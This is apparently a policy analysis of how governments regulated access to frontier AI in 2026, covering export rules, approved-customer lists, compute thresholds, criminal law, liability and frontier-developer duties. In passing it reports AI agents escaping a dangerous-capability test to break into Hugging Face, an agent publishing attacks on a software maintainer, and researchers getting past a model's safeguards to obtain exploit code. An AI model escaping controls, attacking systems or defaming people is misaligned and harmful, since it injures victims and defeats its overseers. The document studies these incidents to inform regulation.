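Ten days after the government signed the order, the Commerce Department barred "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). Anthropic had released the models three days earlier.

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A provider can see a customer's network address and payment details, but neither reveals citizenship. A German engineer in Ohio looks the same to the provider as an American colleague in the same office. To comply without blocking everyone, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from every user, including the employees of its business customers.

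The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reports that their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's own tests, every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from them.

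Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also saw no factual basis for the government's action. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had one. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government expressing concern.

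On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. For a few days, some customers could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer Fable 5. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

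Nationality is also a poor guide to who will build a harmful system. The ban would have stopped a foreign hospital from checking its own software while leaving an American criminal free to build an attack agent. It could make sense against a foreign state, although the state can get around it by paying an American to open an account.

Anthropic now requires identity documents from individuals who apply to its cybersecurity programme. These documents cover only a small number of specialists and wouldn't let the company enforce a ban on foreigners among the general public. The government has relied more on approving organisations than on excluding individuals.

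### Approving customers by name

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" without any law or oversight.

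Government approval soon applied more broadly. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of cybersecurity partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disputed this.

A provider can enforce a list of approved organisations far more easily than a nationality rule, since it only has to open accounts for those organisations. But the list doesn't control what happens inside them. If each approved person has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, as in the earlier example of access tiers, the chance of at least one leak in a year across 20 organisations with 25 users each is about 39%. Government approval of Anthropic's partners would probably not have prevented the reported leak of Mythos Preview through a contractor, because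 officials who approve an organisation don't check each contractor's staff.

Lists also disadvantage those left out, who can't find out how to get in. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that works in ways nobody outside the administration understands. The government met its own 1 August deadline for the testing framework, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

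Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners. If a hospital knew it needed, say, phishing-resistant logins and a named security officer, it could get them.

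Allies can lose access too. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico story, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it initially offered only to American organisations. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

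Leaving out AISI could make a model less safe, because AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test, while other testers found none. If other governments responded in kind, each would test only its own companies' models, and might never learn about weaknesses the others found.

### Checking who rents computing power

Rules against money laundering require banks to verify who their customers are. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar checks for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. These companies would keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. The checks would apply only above a threshold, which the government would adjust over time so that they covered little beyond frontier development.

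Egan and Heim saw an advantage in regulating cloud computing over controlling the sale of chips. A cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer rents and cut the customer off at any time, while a seller can't take a chip back.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that these duties would have extended to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

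The proposal never became law. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* records no step after the public consultation ended in April 2024. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025.

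The identity check would have been the more useful part against ordinary builders, because it applied to rentals of any size. A foreign criminal who rented one chip for an afternoon would have left a verified name, or at least a false one that the police could investigate. The check would not have stopped the criminal from fine-tuning a model, and an American criminal could have rented the same chip without it.

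### The rule on remote access

In November 2026 the same agency adopted a rule to stop China and other countries under a US arms embargo from renting advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

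The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that use the controlled American chips. Suppliers and operators need a licence if a centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based in those countries or have a parent company there. Linked data centres count together towards this limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

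At the rate assumed earlier, 750 chips together perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They could finish the example of fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model in:

4.2 × 10^18 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 14 seconds

A frontier run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. The rule therefore hinders frontier training by companies from the listed countries but does not restrict small builders.

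It would not have stopped distillation either. If Alibaba had trained a 70-billion-parameter model on all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic accuses it of collecting, and each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the training would have taken about 6.3 × 10^22 operations, or two and a half days on 750 chips.

Data centres must now find out who owns their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must obtain records of these checks and, if a centre provides too little information, resolve that warning sign before going ahead. Ownership is easier to check than every user's citizenship, though a customer can hide behind a shell company. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote computing used to train or supply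 models for companies from the listed countries, which makes it harder to use an intermediary.

Lawful businesses will bear some of the cost. Centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that licensing could delay projects and reduce the revenue that lenders expect from a data centre.

The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. The rule also works only while the best chips depend on American technology, because a country that makes its own can rent them to anyone.

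### Thresholds in law

Several laws use the amount of training computation to decide which models need special care. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. The table compares these thresholds with the fine-tuning example, at the same assumed price of $3 per chip-hour.

| Training run | Operations | Approximate computing cost |
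|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | $9 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | $21 million |
| California and New York threshold | 10^26 | $210 million |

A builder can start from a model above the threshold, so the EU also needed a test for when modifying a model brings a provider's duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the cutoff at more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the original model poses systemic risk and the builder can't find out how much computation went into it, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations. The new duties cover only the modification.

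Suppose the original developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the whole model doesn't change the number of parameters, so a builder would have to use more than 5 trillion tokens to pass the test. The builder in the example used 10 million, which is 500,000 times fewer. California's law likewise applies only to someone who uses or intends to use 10^26 operations themselves.

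These tests exclude nearly everyone who builds harmful systems by altering a model. The creator of WormGPT would have been far below the limit, as would anyone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model or only adds instructions and scaffolding.

Applying rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation is mostly sensible. Computation is a fair proxy for a model's general ability, and a high threshold spares students and small companies from rules they could not afford to follow. But regulators can learn almost nothing about a system's aims from the computation used to train it. The thresholds also go out of date. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10^26 operations could be matched with 10^25 in about two years. A lower threshold would cover the newer model, but also many more harmless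 ones.

### Is it a crime to build a harmful system?

Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that little could prevent malevolent AI until creating it became a crime. No country appears to have a general offence of making an AI system with a harmful objective, but some laws against criminal tools cover many such systems.

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to create or adapt a program intending that somebody will use it to break into or damage computers. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Fraud Act has a similar offence for tools used in fraud, with a maximum of ten years. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the intentional production of programs designed mainly for attacks on computers.

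American federal law focuses on what people do with a tool. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. It does not create an offence of building such a tool. Prosecutors can sometimes charge a builder with conspiracy or attempt before any attack succeeds, but they need evidence beyond the dangerous program itself.

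The difference would matter for CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that researchers never saw run against a live target. British prosecutors could charge its builder for making it if they could prove the intention, while American prosecutors might have to wait for evidence of a planned attack. The difference would not matter for JadePuffer's operator, who committed several serious crimes by using the agent and whom nobody has publicly identified.

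Requiring prosecutors to prove intent protects penetration testers and security researchers, who build the same tools as criminals. The British act, however, also covers anyone who supplies a program believing that criminals are likely to use it, which could worry a researcher who publishes an attack agent for others to study. These laws do little to deter criminals in countries that don't prosecute or extradite them, and even less to deter state-backed groups like APT28.

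WXXI News reports that members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of open-weight models without safeguards in late April 2026. One of them, Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said he was frightened by how readily available the models were.

Congress could make it a crime to alter a model in this way, to publish the altered model, or only to supply it for a criminal purpose. A ban on all alteration would also cover the security and safety researchers who need models that don't refuse. A ban on publishing, like removal from hosting platforms, would stop mostly casual users, because others could still get the files from foreign sites. An offence of knowingly supplying an altered model to criminals would do the least harm to lawful users. It would fit the sellers of WormGPT 4, who advertised a tool for crime, and would rarely apply to a platform that hosts thousands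 of models without knowing who uses them.

### Paying for a careless builder's damage

Criminal law rarely applies to someone who builds a harmful AI system through carelessness, because most of the relevant offences require intention. Victims can still sue, but the claim has to be against the people or companies behind the system, because an AI system isn't a legal person and can't owe damages.

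A Canadian tribunal applied this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounted fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

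Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked, might have had a defamation claim against its operator. In California, the operator could not have avoided liability by blaming the agent, but could still have argued that nobody could foresee what it would do. The agent had been instructed to blog often and never stand down, and no human read its posts, which would have weakened that argument. But Shambaugh didn't know who the operator was, so liability would have helped him only if the platform could have identified the account's owner.

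The EU's new rules on defective products apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and they count software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The rules cover injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not damage to a reputation, so they wouldn't have helped Shambaugh. They also exempt free software developed outside any business, including agent software that volunteers write.

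Liability works best against builders with money and a reputation to protect. OpenAI could pay for the damage its agents did at Hugging Face, and the prospect of paying gives such a company a reason to act on warnings. Liability may not deter a hobbyist who has nothing to lose. Compulsory insurance could cover the damage such a hobbyist causes, but it would price out many harmless hobbyists too. If the model's provider had to pay instead, it would probably apply stricter filters to everyone.

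### Duties on frontier developers

California and the EU both had laws on frontier models in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack is some evidence of what such laws can do.

California's SB 53 requires developers that are above the threshold and have annual revenue over $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must explain how the company limits those risks, including risks from its internal use of models, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not prescribe safeguards or a level of security, so a company can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

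The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets out these requirements in more detail. Signatories need safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning. The code's examples include filtering training data, monitoring requests, and initially limiting access to vetted users. Signatories must also secure their model weights against threats including criminal groups and insiders.

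| | California | EU act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | The developer chooses them and publishes its approach | The provider must reduce systemic risks; the code lists suitable methods |
| Security of weights | The developer describes its practices for unreleased weights | The provider must protect the model adequately; the code sets out specific measures |
| Theft of weights | A reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury | Under the code, a serious breach calls for a report within five days |
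| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million. California's fine would hardly register.

Neither law prevented the Hugging Face attack. A duty to test models may even have helped create the conditions for it, since the agents escaped during a test of dangerous skills. California's rules on incidents also fit the attack badly. A loss of control counts as an incident if somebody is killed or injured, which did not happen. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Regulators could improve on these rules by requiring developers to report any break-in by their own agents. Developers would also need a duty to look for such break-ins, since OpenAI took more than a week to connect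 the attack to its agents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. These state laws may not last, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws on AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The federal government has otherwise relied on voluntary promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December.

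Export law no longer gives developers a separate reason to guard weights. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the export of some advanced closed models' weights, but the government never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule on remote access removed that category of controls.

For ordinary users, the main drawbacks of these laws are stricter filters and later releases. Open-weight developers have a harder problem, because no known safeguard survives every attempt to remove it once people have the weights. A company that takes the EU's requirements seriously might keep a strong model closed or withhold it from Europe.

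A foreign developer might publish a model's weights despite the EU's rules. The EU act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and has no exemption for open-weight models with systemic risk. If Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is above the act's systemic-risk threshold, the Commission could demand information, impose a fine or order the model's withdrawal from that market. It could not retrieve copies that people in Europe have already downloaded, and it has no authority over builders who use the model elsewhere.
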